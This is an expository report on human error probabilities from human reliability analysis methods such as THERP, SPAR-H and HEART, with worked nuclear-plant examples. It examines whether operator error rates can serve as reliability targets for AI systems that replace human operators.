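# Human error probabilities as reliability targets for AI systems

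## What a human error probability is and why it is proposed as a target for AI

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of methods for identifying the errors people might make while running a hazardous system and estimating how likely they are. It was first developed for work on nuclear weapons and nuclear power stations, and analysts now also use it in air traffic control and the oil industry. Its main numerical output is the human error probability (HEP), the probability that a person errs on a given task. For a simple, practised action, the HEP is often near one in a thousand.

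Developers now want AI systems to do some of the work of trained operators, and human error probabilities (HEPs) look like a ready-made standard for those systems. If an operator turns the wrong switch once in a thousand attempts, an AI system that does so no more often would seem good enough for the job. This report uses the term "human benchmark" for the rule that an AI system is reliable enough if its error rate is no higher than that of the operator it replaces. Whether the rule is sound depends largely on what an HEP is.

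### Errors divided by opportunities

The standard definition comes from two analysts at Sandia Laboratories in New Mexico. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, define the HEP as the probability that an error will occur when someone performs a given task. Ideally it comes from a count:

HEP = (number of errors of a given type) / (number of opportunities for that error)

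An error here is an action that falls outside the limits the system can tolerate, and the term does not imply blame. An operator who takes 3.1 seconds to respond to an alarm one day and 2.3 seconds the next has usually made no error, because the difference does not affect the plant. Leaving out a step is an error, and so is doing it wrongly, too late or in the wrong order. Sabotage does not count as error, because the handbook deals only with people who are trying to do the right thing.

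Suppose an operator has to open a valve by turning one switch in a row of switches with similar labels, and the human error probability (HEP) for picking the wrong switch is one in a thousand. This means that over a very large number of selections, trained people working in the conditions the figure applies to would turn the wrong switch about once per thousand selections. A crew that makes six selections a day makes about 2,190 a year, and should expect about two of them to be wrong.

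With a human error probability of 0.001 per selection, an error can come at any point in a thousand selections, or not at all. If the selections are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, and the chance of none is about 37%. The probability is per selection, not per hour or per year. Swain and Guttmann had earlier used the term "human error rate", but gave it up because some readers assumed that a rate must involve time.

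The HEP also doesn't measure the consequences of an error. Turning the wrong switch might do nothing, or it might disable a safety pump, and the HEP is the same in both cases. Swain and Guttmann give the example of a cup of coffee that spills on the floor but could have spilled on the control board. The spill counts as an error even though, by luck, nothing worse happened.

Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, list the assumptions behind the handbook's figures. Unless a table specifies otherwise, the plant is running normally, with no emergency to put the operators under unusual stress. The staff are licensed or otherwise qualified and have been in their present jobs for at least six months. They are not wearing protective clothing, the control room is tolerably lit and quiet, and the plant's administrative controls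 are about average for the industry. An error probability of one in a thousand under these assumptions would need adjustment before it could be applied to the same operator turning the same switch during an accident.

Ideally, an HEP is calculated from counts of errors and opportunities for error, but often nobody has counted either. Swain and Guttmann apply the term to any estimate, including one based on judgment, and they give a range for most of their values. An entry of .01 (.002 to .02) means that their best estimate is one in a hundred, and that they see only about a 10% chance that the HEP lies outside the range from one in 500 to one in 50. Bell and Swain add that these ranges are subjective and are not statistical confidence limits.

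### From a single action to the risk of a plant

The nominal HEP is the value an analyst finds in a table, before adjusting it for a particular plant. Conditions that raise or lower the HEP, such as stress, available time, training, and the quality of labels and instructions, are called performance shaping factors (PSFs). For example, an analyst who follows Bell and Swain's procedure and finds very poor labels on a panel will raise the HEP towards the top of its range.

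A conditional HEP is the probability of an error given that an earlier action succeeded or failed. Swain and Guttmann imagine a technician who calibrates two gauges, with a 5% chance of error on each taken alone. If the two tasks were independent, the technician would get both wrong once in 400 attempts. But a technician who has just got the first gauge wrong might have a 20% chance of getting the second wrong, in which case both would be wrong once in 100 attempts. HRA practitioners call this link between failures dependence.

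Recovery is the detection and correction of an error before it has its effect. The operator notices the wrong switch and turns it back, or a colleague checking the work catches the mistake. Recovery can matter more than the original error rate. In *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction*, Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin (2026) give a simplified case in which a person fails at a task 5% of the time and fails to recover from 5% of those errors, so only 0.25% of attempts end in failure. This calculation assumes that people who have just made an error can correct it as well as they normally would, which the gauge example gives some reason to doubt. The rate of initial errors can therefore be many times the rate of uncorrected errors, and anyone who quotes a "human error rate" has to make clear which one they mean.

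Human error probabilities feed into a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that combines equipment and human failures to estimate how often accidents will happen. The model represents an operator failure as a human failure event, such as "crew fails to start backup cooling in time". Such an event usually covers several steps, of which turning the right switch may be only one, so its probability can be much higher than the one in a thousand for a single step.

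### Where the figures came from, and what they were for

HRA began in the 1950s with efforts to make weapons more reliable. *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) traces its history mostly through the work of Alan Swain of Sandia. At a Human Factors Society symposium in 1962, Swain presented an early version of the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), the first formal HRA method. For the rest of the decade, his group collected data on human performance, mainly to support the assembly of nuclear weapons, and kept it in a Sandia "error rate bank". In 1969, Swain and Jens Rasmussen, of the Risø laboratory in Denmark, discussed whether THERP would work for nuclear power.

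The first big application was the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 reactor safety study, known as WASH-1400. Swain and Guttmann were its human reliability analysts, but the study printed only summaries of their work, and readers had trouble seeing where the numbers came from. Swain (1978) reports in *Summary of Project to Develop Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* that by September 1978 the two had spent two years on a handbook that would expand those analyses. The draft came out in 1980, the year after the accident at Three Mile Island, and the final version in 1983.

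Boring cites a count of 39 distinct HRA methods as of 2009, and regards all the methods after THERP as refinements of it or attempts to fix its shortcomings. The HEP has remained in use throughout. IDHEAS-ECA, a newer method from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, models an action in terms of mental functions such as detection, understanding and decision-making, but still calculates an HEP. Across methods, Boring says, HEPs range from 1 in 100,000 for very reliable performance to 1 for certain failure. Boring gives nominal values for skilled actions of around 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, which puts the familiar 1 in 1,000 at the more reliable end of ordinary skilled work.

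These analyses were meant to find where a plant depends too heavily on people. According to the NRC's training slides, people may be the main source of risk in some safety-critical applications, ahead of the hardware. An analysis can show which human failures contribute most to that risk and which fixes should come first. Swain and Guttmann held that equipment design, written procedures and management are the main causes of most errors by trained staff, and that comparatively few are due to the individual. A high HEP for the row of similar switches was therefore a reason to relabel them or move them apart.

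Rough numbers are enough for comparing designs. Swain and Guttmann thought their probabilities adequate for judging the relative merits of different designs and procedures within a plant, and for "gross comparisons among plants". If every figure in the tables were three times too high, an analyst comparing two control panels would probably still pick the better one. A benchmark for AI needs more accurate numbers. If operators err once in 3,000 attempts but the table says one in 1,000, an AI system could match the table and still make errors three times as often as the people it replaces.

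### The argument for the human benchmark

AI developers often treat human performance as the "gold standard", according to Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin, who work on robots that handle radioactive material inside sealed cabinets. They suspect that the 95% sometimes informally quoted for human performance on a given task comes from tests such as image recognition. Businesses use a similar standard, as the title of Fortune's *Companies want AI to be better than the average human* (2025) indicates. The HRA tables look like a big improvement on an informal 95%, since they cover trained people doing specified jobs.

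Human operators still run nuclear control rooms, and Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025), in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, do not expect fully autonomous plants soon. They do expect AI to take on more responsibility for control, with a human able to step in, and they see machine control of some hazardous processes as the long-term direction. *NuHF-Claw* (2026) presents an AI agent for digital control rooms that continuously estimates the operator's HEPs and uses probabilistic safety limits to constrain its own recommendations. The operator still makes the decisions, and the HEPs still describe human performance. The human benchmark goes further by using the operator's HEP as the standard the machine must meet.

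That step needs an argument, which can be put as four premises and a conclusion:

1. The HRA figure is how often trained operators err on the task.
2. The AI's measured error rate counts the same thing under the same conditions.
3. Equal error rates bring equal risk.
4. The risk with the human operator is acceptable.

Conclusion: an AI system that matches the figure is reliable enough.

In the switch example, suppose that an AI system makes 80 wrong selections in 100,000 tests, a rate of 0.8 in a thousand compared with the operator's one in a thousand. Suppose also that the plant actually needs this action once every ten years, and that a wrong selection then leads directly to an accident. In the risk model, the operator's error rate gives one accident in 10,000 years. Replacing it with the AI's rate and changing nothing else gives one in 12,500 years, so if the plant's risk was acceptable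 with the operator, it is still acceptable with the AI.

The conclusion follows from the four premises, but each premise needs its own evidence. Premise 1 is about people, and it fails if the table is wrong. Premise 2 is about measurement. A human error rate that already allows for recovery measures something different from an AI error rate that counts errors in first answers.

Premise 3 concerns the consequences of errors. Fortune gives the example of an AI that detects anomalies better than a doctor on average but is more likely to miss the most aggressive cancers. Its error rate would be lower, but its errors could well do more harm. The switch calculation hides this problem by treating every wrong selection as equally bad. Premise 4 is a judgment about how much risk to accept, which an HEP alone cannot settle. HRA analysts often assess a plant because its reliance on people may be a weakness.

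Still, one attraction of the argument is that an error rate of one in a thousand gives developers something definite to test, which a demand that an AI system be "safe" does not. If a system completes about 3,000 independent trials without an error, developers can conclude with 95% confidence that its true error rate in the tested conditions is below one in a thousand. That amount of testing is not unreasonable for a routine action on a simulated panel.

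A target based on human error probability also avoids demanding perfection. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin point out that the complexity of the real world may make error-free performance impossible. If so, a rule that AI systems must never err would exclude all of them, including those that err less than people do, and the plant would keep relying on human operators, who also make errors.

A human error probability target also compares the AI with the real alternative, since an operator will turn the switch if the AI does not. McNeilly's *Stop Complaining AI Isn't Perfect* proposes, as a general rule, judging AI against the "Best Available Human Option". That standard is more demanding than the average human of Fortune's title, and the HRA tables are closer to the average. Their nominal values assume ordinary qualified staff in a plant with ordinary administrative controls, so a plant with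 an unusually good crew could install an AI system that meets the nominal figure and have more errors than before.

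## How THERP calculates an operator's error probability

An analyst using THERP breaks a job into small steps, lists the errors an operator could make at each one, and looks up a nominal probability for each error, such as one in a thousand. The analyst then adjusts these probabilities for the working conditions and the presence of other people, and combines them into a total for the job, which can be far higher or lower than a nominal figure. In *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, their slides for an NRC training course, Kelly and Boring (2009) call THERP historically the most widely used HRA method and say that analysts often misapply it by picking one value for a whole job without breaking it into steps.

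Bell and Swain apply the whole method to one emergency. About an hour after a small leak opens in a reactor's cooling system, the operators are working through a written emergency procedure. They must keep the reactor's pressure and temperature within a safe range, start cooling the plant, and watch the level in a tank of emergency cooling water. When the level falls to six feet, they must open two valves so that the pumps can draw water from the bottom of the reactor building instead.

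### Listing the possible errors

The analyst first needs to know how operators carry out the procedure in practice. Someone who knows the job walks the analyst through it at the control panels, pointing out each switch and display, until the analyst could do the job or at least fully understand it. The written text isn't enough because, at the plant in the example, an instruction to "verify" that a valve is open also means to open it if it is closed.

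The walk-through also shows which actions operators think of as one task. In the example, they adjust four valves together, so an operator who forgets one will forget all four, and the analyst enters one possible omission instead of four. The analyst also enters the error of turning the wrong switch for the last valve, because a similar switch is next to the correct one.

THERP analysts distinguish errors of omission, in which the operator skips a step, from errors of commission, in which the operator does a step wrongly. Misreading a meter and choosing the wrong switch are both errors of commission. Analysts seldom consider actions that no instruction called for. They may account for an operator choosing the wrong switch, but they don't usually work out which switch that will be or what turning it will do to the plant. Most THERP totals therefore include no human figure to compare with an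 AI system's rate of uninstructed actions.

Most of the handbook's values are also for following rules, not for diagnosing what has gone wrong. A separate model covers errors of diagnosis. Its probability of failure applies to the control-room crew as a whole and depends on the time since the first clear sign of trouble. In the leak example, Bell and Swain assume that the crew has already made the right diagnosis, so their total excludes the risk of a diagnostic error.

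The analyst then draws the errors as an event tree. Each possible error is a fork, with success on the left branch and failure on the right, and the forks follow the order of the work. The probability of any path through the tree is the product of the probabilities along it. If one error is enough to make the job fail, the analyst only has to follow the path on which everything goes right. With error probabilities p1, p2 and so on up to pn, the total is:

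P(failure) = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2) … (1 − pn)

Bell and Swain identify 27 errors that the control room operators could make. The engineers who model the plant's equipment decide which errors matter. In this example, they decide that nine would make the response fail and sixteen would not. They set the other two aside for separate study because of the accident at Three Mile Island.

### Looking up the nominal values

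The final 1983 handbook has 27 tables. According to Kelly and Boring, the values come from expert estimates and from data on reactor control rooms, bomb-building and chemical processing. The entries below are among those that Bell and Swain use in their examples. The last column is the mean, which is calculated from the median and the error factor.

| Error | Median HEP | Error factor | 5th to 95th percentile | Mean HEP |
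|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitting a step: more than 10 steps, operator checks each one off | 0.003 | 3 | 0.001 to 0.009 | 0.0037 |
| Omitting a step: 10 steps or fewer, no check-off | 0.003 | 3 | 0.001 to 0.009 | 0.0037 |
| Omitting a step: more than 10 steps, no check-off | 0.01 | 3 | 0.0033 to 0.03 | 0.012 |
| Omitting a step: operator does not use the written procedure | 0.05 | 5 | 0.01 to 0.25 | 0.081 |
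| Misreading a digital display | 0.001 | 3 | 0.0003 to 0.003 | 0.0012 |
| Misreading a graph | 0.01 | 3 | 0.0033 to 0.03 | 0.012 |
| Choosing the wrong control among similar ones that differ only in their labels | 0.003 | 3 | 0.001 to 0.009 | 0.0037 |
| Choosing the wrong control when the panel groups them by function | 0.001 | 3 | 0.0003 to 0.003 | 0.0012 |
| Turning a two-position switch the wrong way | 0.0001 | 10 | 0.00001 to 0.001 | 0.00027 |

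The tables list an error probability of one in a thousand for only some actions. For selecting a switch from a row of similar ones that differ only in their labels, the handbook gives three in a thousand, or one in a thousand if the designers have grouped the switches by function.

Each tabled value is the median of a lognormal distribution, so the logarithm of the HEP is normally distributed. The true HEP is therefore as likely to be more than three times the median as less than a third of it. The error factor gives the width of the distribution. Dividing the median by the error factor gives the 5th percentile, and multiplying by it gives the 95th.

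The bell curve is symmetrical only on the logarithmic scale. On the ordinary scale the high values stretch out further than the low ones, and they pull the mean above the median:

mean = median × exp(σ²/2), where σ = ln(error factor) / 1.645

The 1.645 is the number of standard deviations between the middle of a normal distribution and its 95th percentile. For an error factor of 3, σ is about 0.67 and the mean is 1.25 times the median. For an error factor of 10, σ is 1.40 and the mean is about 2.7 times the median.

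The difference between the median and the mean matters to anyone using a table entry as a target. If the distribution describes how HEPs vary from one plant to another, the average error rate across all plants is the mean, which is higher than the median listed in the table. An AI system that turned two-position switches the wrong way once in 10,000 times would then match the table but make only about 37% as many errors as the average operator.

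The lognormal distribution is also an approximation, because it has no upper limit and a probability can't exceed 1. One of Bell and Swain's entries has a median of 0.5 and an error factor of 5, which would put the 95th percentile at 2.5, so they cut it off at 1.

### Adjusting for the conditions

Performance shaping factors (PSFs) enter the calculation in two ways, one of which is the choice of table entry. For example, whether a procedure has boxes for checking off each step is a PSF, and the handbook gives separate values for procedures with and without them. Bell and Swain show how large the combined effect of such details can be in the monthly test of an emergency cooling pump, which ends with an operator returning three valves and a switch to their normal positions.

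In a well-designed plant, the two motor-operated valves have neighboring controls that the operator treats as one, and the hand-operated valve is easy to identify. That leaves three possible omissions at 0.003 each, for a total error probability of about 0.01. In a worse plant, the valve controls are far apart, look like others on the panel, and have to be held until the valve has finished moving. The hand-operated valve sticks and has no position indicator. For an equally capable operator, the event tree then has ten forks instead of three, and the total is about 0.03.

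The other way is to multiply the tabled value. Kelly and Boring list multipliers of 1, 2, 4, 5 and 10, depending on the stress, the type of task and the operator's experience. For experienced operators under moderately high stress, Bell and Swain double the HEP for a step-by-step task such as turning a switch. They multiply it by five for a dynamic task, in which the operator must monitor something continuously or track several things at once. The result is the basic HEP, which accounts for the conditions but not yet for what other people do or what happened earlier.

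In the leak example, the operators are under moderately high stress because they are in an emergency. This stress raises the chance of misreading the pressure chart from 0.006 to 0.03, because reading it is part of continuous monitoring. It raises the chance of forgetting to start the cooldown from 0.01 to 0.02. For a colleague working elsewhere in the plant in protective clothing, Bell and Swain double the HEPs once for stress and again for the clothing, although they concede that some analysts might find this too pessimistic.

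### Allowing for dependence

Suppose that two operators each fail at a task once in a thousand times, and that the plant is in trouble only if both fail. If their failures are independent, both will fail once in a million times. But operators in one control room read the same procedure and the same displays, and one may trust the other to get it right. THERP accounts for this with five levels of dependence. In the formulas below, k is the second operator's basic HEP.

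| Dependence | Chance that the second operator fails if the first has failed | With k = 0.001 | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 0.051 | 0.00005 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 0.144 | 0.00014 |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 0.5005 | 0.0005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |

Each formula is a weighted average of k and 1, the probability of certain failure. The 1 has a weight of 5% at low dependence, about 14% at moderate and 50% at high. In the earlier example, a technician has a 5% chance of error on each of two gauges. With moderate dependence, an error on the first gauge would raise the chance of error on the second to about 19%, close to the 20% that Swain and Guttmann imagined.

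The weights limit how much a second person can help. At low dependence, the second operator will miss at least 5% of the first operator's errors, however skilled they are. If the second operator's own HEP fell from 0.001 to 0.0001, the chance that both fail would fall by less than 2%. A second person therefore reduces the error probability by a factor of about 20, 7 or 2, depending almost entirely on whether the analyst picks low, moderate or high dependence. Two copies of the same AI model may have even more in common than two operators.

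Analysts choose the level of dependence by judgment, and Bell and Swain say there are "no cut-and-dried rules" for it. They advise analysts to ask first whether the two actions are completely independent or completely dependent. If neither is true, the analyst should choose low dependence for a case close to independence, high for one close to complete dependence, and moderate if they can't tell.

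In the leak example, two operators are left in the control room, and one is mostly on the telephone directing the colleague elsewhere in the plant. Bell and Swain judge that the operator on the telephone will largely rely on the other control room operator to get things right but will still catch about half of the errors, which is high dependence.

Dependence can also link one person's successive actions. Kelly and Boring call it direct when the outcome of one task affects the next, for instance when a failure makes the operator so anxious that another failure becomes more likely. They call it indirect when an outside condition changes the relation between the tasks. Stress creates indirect dependence if it makes operators defer to the shift supervisor on decisions they would normally make themselves, but not if it only raises both HEPs.

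A failure can also make the next one less likely. In another of Kelly and Boring's examples, the first failure sets off a sound that makes the operator more careful. The five formulas cover only positive dependence, so an analyst has to estimate a case like this another way.

### Recovery and the total

Analysts often leave recovery until last, to save work. Accounting for it can only lower the estimated accident frequency, so they can skip it if the estimate is already low enough. An HEP from a finished plant study may therefore leave out some of the ways operators would have caught their own mistakes.

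These are the nine errors that matter in the leak example. The last column is the chance that one operator makes the error and the other fails to catch it.

| Error | Nominal HEP | With stress | With the second operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgets to monitor pressure and temperature | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0102 |
| Misreads the pressure chart | 0.006 | 0.03 | 0.0155 |
| Misreads the digital temperature display | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |
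| Misreads the graph of safe pressures and temperatures | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0263 |
| Forgets to start the cooldown | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0102 |
| Fails to respond to the tank level | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0102 |
| Misreads the tank level | 0.003 | 0.015 | 0.0076 |
| Chooses the wrong valve switches | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Turns the valve switches the wrong way | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| **At least one of the nine** | **0.051** | **0.153** | **0.082** |

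For the last error, Bell and Swain use 0.001, the top of its range, so that it does not drop out of the example.

The total of 8.2% is about eight times the largest nominal value in the table and 82 times the smallest. Stress triples the risk, and the second operator then removes nearly half of it. Bell and Swain add one form of recovery, an alarm that sounds when the tank is nearly empty and may remind operators who have forgotten to watch the level. They assume that ten alarms are sounding by then, and that the operators have a 5% chance of failing to respond to any particular one. The alarm lowers the total to 7.3% and can't lower it much further, because it helps with only one of the nine errors.

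Improving the control room would lower the total error probability. Replacing the pressure chart with a digital meter would cut it to about 6.0%, redrawing the graph to make it easier to read would cut it to 5.5%, and doing both would cut it to 4.2%. These rough estimates are enough to compare the changes.

The total is less reliable as a measure of how often operators fail. If another analyst judged that the operator on the telephone was paying more attention, and so chose low dependence instead of high, the total would be about 1.3% instead of 8.2%, with every other number unchanged and no credit for the alarm. An AI system that failed in 4% of such emergencies would fail about half as often as the operators by the first analyst's estimate, but about three times as often by the second's.

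### A routine test with a second checker

Besides the leak emergency, Bell and Swain work through a routine monthly job. An experienced operator tests an emergency diesel generator and at the end must make sure it is set to start automatically. If the operator leaves it on manual, it won't start when the plant needs it. The written procedure has more than ten items, each with a space for initials. The operator is under no unusual stress, so the multiplier is 1.

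The obvious table entry is 0.003, for omitting a step from a long procedure with check-off. But that entry assumes that the operator uses the procedure and checks off the steps properly. The handbook puts the chance that the operator doesn't use the procedure at all at 5%, and the chance that an operator who does use it doesn't check off the steps properly at 50%. There are then three ways to leave the generator on manual:

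- The operator doesn't use the procedure and forgets the step: 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025.
- The operator uses the procedure without checking off properly, and omits the step: 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.00475.
- The operator uses the procedure properly and still omits the step: 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.003 = 0.0014.

The sum is 0.0087, which Bell and Swain round to 0.009. This is three times the obvious table entry, and more than half of it comes from operators who use the procedure but don't check off the steps properly. The 50% figure is for an analyst who knows nothing about the plant's habits. The total would be 0.0054 if everyone who used the procedure checked off every step properly, and 0.012 if nobody did.

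Bell and Swain then add a second person. After the test, the supervisor is supposed to send another operator to check the switch. The supervisor has a 1% chance of forgetting to give the order, and the second operator a 0.1% chance of forgetting to carry it out. An operator who does look at the switch has a 5% chance of not noticing that it is wrong. Bell and Swain consider 5% high for such a simple check, and explain that people who expect a switch to be in the right position tend to see it there. The chance that the check fails is:

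0.01 + (0.99 × 0.001) + (0.99 × 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.06

The chance that the generator stays on manual is then 0.009 × 0.06 = 0.00054, or about one in 1,900. This value is not in the tables. It is less than a fifth of the entry for omitting the step, and a seventeenth of the probability without the checker. Bell and Swain warn that a checker usually helps less than this, and that the size of the benefit here depends on the supervisor giving a specific spoken order. Some checks provide no benefit, such as the one in the pump test, where the supervisor signs the completed form only to confirm that the operator has signed it and that the flow reading is acceptable.

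If an AI system took over the generator test, the human benchmark would depend on whether the checker stayed. An AI that replaced both people would have to match their error probability of 0.00054. If the checker stayed, the AI would have to match 0.009, provided that the checker caught its errors as often as a human colleague's.

The consequences also depend on how long an error lasts. With no further checks, a generator left on manual stays that way until the next test, about 720 hours later. If there is no second operator, the generator is then unavailable 0.9% of the time, averaged over many months. An inspection halfway through the month that catches 95% of such errors would cut their average duration from 720 hours to 378, and the unavailability to about 0.5%. Unavailability measures how often the plant would be without its generator, and the inspection lowers it without changing the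 operator's HEP.

### Where the dependence weights come from

The weights of 5%, 14% and 50% have a large effect on these totals but have never had a documented basis. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports that the handbook recommended revising the weights once data became available. Researchers have proposed alternatives, but analysts still use the original formulas, with the weights unchanged after more than 40 years.

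Yang and Park try to estimate the weights from experiments. They replace the five levels with a single degree of dependence, a, which can take any value from 0% to 100%:

P(second action fails, given that the first failed) = [a + (100 − a)k] / 100

Setting a to 5, 14.3 or 50 gives back THERP's formulas for low, moderate and high dependence. If w people fail the first action and m of them also fail the second, then solving for a gives:

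a = 100(m − wk) / [w(1 − k)]

The data come from an Idaho National Laboratory program in which students and professional operators used simplified reactor simulators. Yang and Park use only the students' data, because the professionals rarely made errors on such a simple simulator. The students had to follow a written procedure to raise the reactor from 2% to 50% power.

For one pair of actions, five of the 15 students failed the first, and one of those five (20%) also failed the second. With k set at 0.001, the formula gives a degree of dependence of 19.9%. Yang and Park show eight pairs as examples, with estimates from about 20% to 100%, all above THERP's weight for moderate dependence.

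These estimates come from small samples. Each pair had between 12 and 16 trials, and in every pair only one or two students failed both actions. One of the two estimates of 100% comes from a single student, the only one of 16 to fail the first action, who also failed the second. An estimate based on one failure in five has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 72%, which ranges from almost no dependence to more than THERP's high level. The examples also include no pair with an estimate of zero, where nobody failed both actions.

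The value of k is another weakness. Yang and Park could not measure it, because earlier actions might have influenced every later one. They borrowed 0.001 from SPAR-H, a simplified method that the NRC derived from THERP. But the students failed some actions far more often than that, including step 8.4, which they failed about a third of the time. Yang and Park estimate that step's dependence on an earlier action, step 4.1, at 53%. If k were one third instead of 0.001, the same data would give 30%. The students' overall failure rate on step 8.4 probably includes some dependence already, so the right answer for this pair may lie between 30% and 53%.

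Differences in ability between students could also look like dependence, because a weak student is more likely to fail both actions even if neither affects the other. Licensed operators have all passed the same qualifications, so this effect may well be smaller among them.

Yang and Park also use a regression, which evidently covers more pairs than the eight examples, to examine what makes dependence stronger or weaker. Estimated dependence was about 26 percentage points lower when the two actions took place in different windows of the simulator's display, and about 40 points lower when they were different types of task. It was 28 points higher when the actions called for different kinds of thinking. Yang and Park suggest this may be because operators often diagnose a problem and then act on it, so the two actions are parts of one task. Whether the two steps were on the same page of the procedure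 made no significant difference. The six factors explain about 37% of the variation, and Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary.

All of these pairs are successive actions by one person, so they don't show how often a second operator would miss a colleague's error. The weights had to represent that frequency in the leak example. Yang and Park plan to add more data and to see whether reports of real events at nuclear plants could help. For now, an HEP that uses THERP's formulas to give credit for a second operator depends on weights that nobody has justified.

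## How the figure changes with the task, the conditions and the method

An error probability of one in a thousand describes a simple, practised action in ordinary conditions. Analysts give much higher figures for harder tasks and worse conditions, and lower ones for easy tasks with good support. The figure also depends on which of the roughly fifty HRA methods they use.

### SPAR-H

SPAR-H, the NRC's simplified method based on THERP, has only two nominal error probabilities: 0.001 for an action and 0.01 for a diagnosis. According to *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011), the 0.001 is based on error rates for simple acts such as pressing a button or turning a dial. "Diagnosis" covers all the thinking that goes with the act, from interpreting confusing alarms to merely deciding to act.

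Few human failure events in a plant's risk model involve as little thought as pressing a button. Whaley and colleagues therefore tell analysts to count both diagnosis and action in each event unless they can justify leaving one out. When the two probabilities are small, the analyst adds them, so a typical event has an HEP of 0.011 in ordinary conditions, eleven times the familiar 0.001.

The analyst then rates eight performance shaping factors (PSFs) and multiplies the nominal HEP by a number for each. Kelly and Boring list several levels for every factor. These are some of the adverse ones:

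| Factor | Level | Multiplier for diagnosis | Multiplier for action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available time | Barely adequate | 10 | 10 |
| Stress | High | 2 | 2 |
| Complexity | High | 5 | 5 |
| Experience and training | Low | 10 | 3 |
| Procedures | Not available | 50 | 50 |
| Displays and controls | Missing or misleading | 50 | 50 |
| Fitness for duty | Degraded | 5 | 5 |
| Work processes | Poor | 2 | 5 |

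In Kelly and Boring's example, a crew has to restore a plant's service water, which cools its equipment. The crew has barely enough time, is under high stress and faces a highly complex task:

0.001 × 10 × 2 × 5 = 0.1

Multiplying several adverse factors together can give a probability above 1, so SPAR-H has a correction for events with three or more of them. If M is the product of the multipliers, then:

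corrected HEP = (nominal HEP × M) / (nominal HEP × (M − 1) + 1)

For the service-water crew, the corrected HEP is 0.1 / 1.099, or about 0.091, slightly below the uncorrected 0.1 given in the slides. The correction would matter more for a diagnosis in the same conditions, where it would lower the HEP from 1 to 0.50.

Kelly and Boring assume that the crew can easily tell what is wrong, and leave diagnosis out of the calculation. The later guidance by Whaley and colleagues, who include both Kelly and Boring, makes that exception rare. It also warns against double counting. If a task is stressful and complex only because time is short, the analyst should usually penalize the shortage of time alone. An analyst could therefore reach any of these figures for the service-water event, depending on how they read the situation:

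| What the analyst includes | HEP |
|---|---|
| Action, ordinary conditions | 0.001 |
| Action, short of time | 0.01 |
| Action, with all three adverse factors | 0.091 |
| Diagnosis and action, with all three adverse factors for both | 0.55 |

Some of the levels have sharp boundaries. Extra time for a diagnosis cuts the HEP by a factor of ten, but it counts only if the crew has more than 30 minutes. An analyst who estimates 31 minutes instead of 29 may therefore lower the HEP from 0.01 to 0.001. Whaley and colleagues caution against relying on such precise estimates.

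The operator's state also affects the HEP. Fatigue, cold medicine that causes drowsiness, or bad news from home can all count as degraded fitness. Whaley and colleagues note that even people used to night shifts think less well in the early hours. The same operator might therefore have an HEP of 0.001 for a simple action at 10 a.m. and 0.005 at 4 a.m. the next day. An AI system that matched the second figure could make errors five times as often as a rested operator.

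Kelly and Boring give their students a case with a misleading display. A technician using the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, typed the wrong mode, corrected it and started the treatment. The machine delivered a huge overdose but displayed an error message suggesting that it had delivered nothing, so the technician tried twice more. According to the slides, the patient received a total of 75,000 rads, while the machine reported 20. The students have to work out the HEP for themselves, but the multiplier for a misleading display alone would raise the HEP for diagnosis from 0.01 to 0.5 before any correction. Nearly all of that figure is due to the machine, so 0.5 would be far too lenient a target for an AI system unless the AI had to rely on the same display.

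### HEART

The human error assessment and reduction technique (HEART), which J. C. Williams introduced in the mid-1980s, is still widely used in the UK. The analyst starts by matching the whole task to one of nine generic types, each with a nominal error probability. The highest, 0.55, is for a totally unfamiliar task done at speed with no real idea of the consequences. Restoring a system to its original state by following a procedure, with some checking, has a probability of 0.003. The lowest, 0.00002, is for responding correctly to a system command when an automated supervisory system interprets the state of the plant.

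The highest value is 27,500 times the lowest. The lowest is for a person helped by a machine, so an AI system held to it would have to match the combined performance of both.

HEART has 38 error-producing conditions, which are its version of PSFs. Each has a maximum multiplier, such as 17 for unfamiliarity, and the analyst judges what proportion of the maximum effect applies. The multiplier for each condition is:

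(maximum − 1) × proportion + 1

The HEP is the nominal value times all the multipliers. Suppose that an inexperienced operator has to isolate a bypass route at a plant that may soon close. The nominal value is 0.003, and the analyst finds five error-producing conditions:

| Condition | Maximum | Proportion | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperience | 3 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Having to use the opposite of a familiar technique | 6 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
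| Misjudging the risk | 4 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| Conflicting objectives | 2.5 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Low morale | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.12 |

Together, the multipliers come to about 90, which gives an HEP of 0.27. A second analyst might agree about the task type and all five conditions but think each condition applied half as strongly. The HEP would then be 0.055, about a fifth as high.

Williams never released all the data behind the multipliers. The nominal values have better support. A later review of about 35,000 papers found 175 usable sources of data, and in most cases these agreed with the original values.

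### Two methods built on collected data

The newer methods start from large collections of error data. The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* describes one in which an action fails if any of five functions fails: detection, understanding, decision-making, execution, or coordination between teams. The base HEP for each function depends on how familiar the scenario is, how good the information is and how complex the task is. Another 17 factors, such as noise, staffing and fatigue, then modify it. The analyst separately calculates the chance of running out of time from the distributions of the time available and the time needed.

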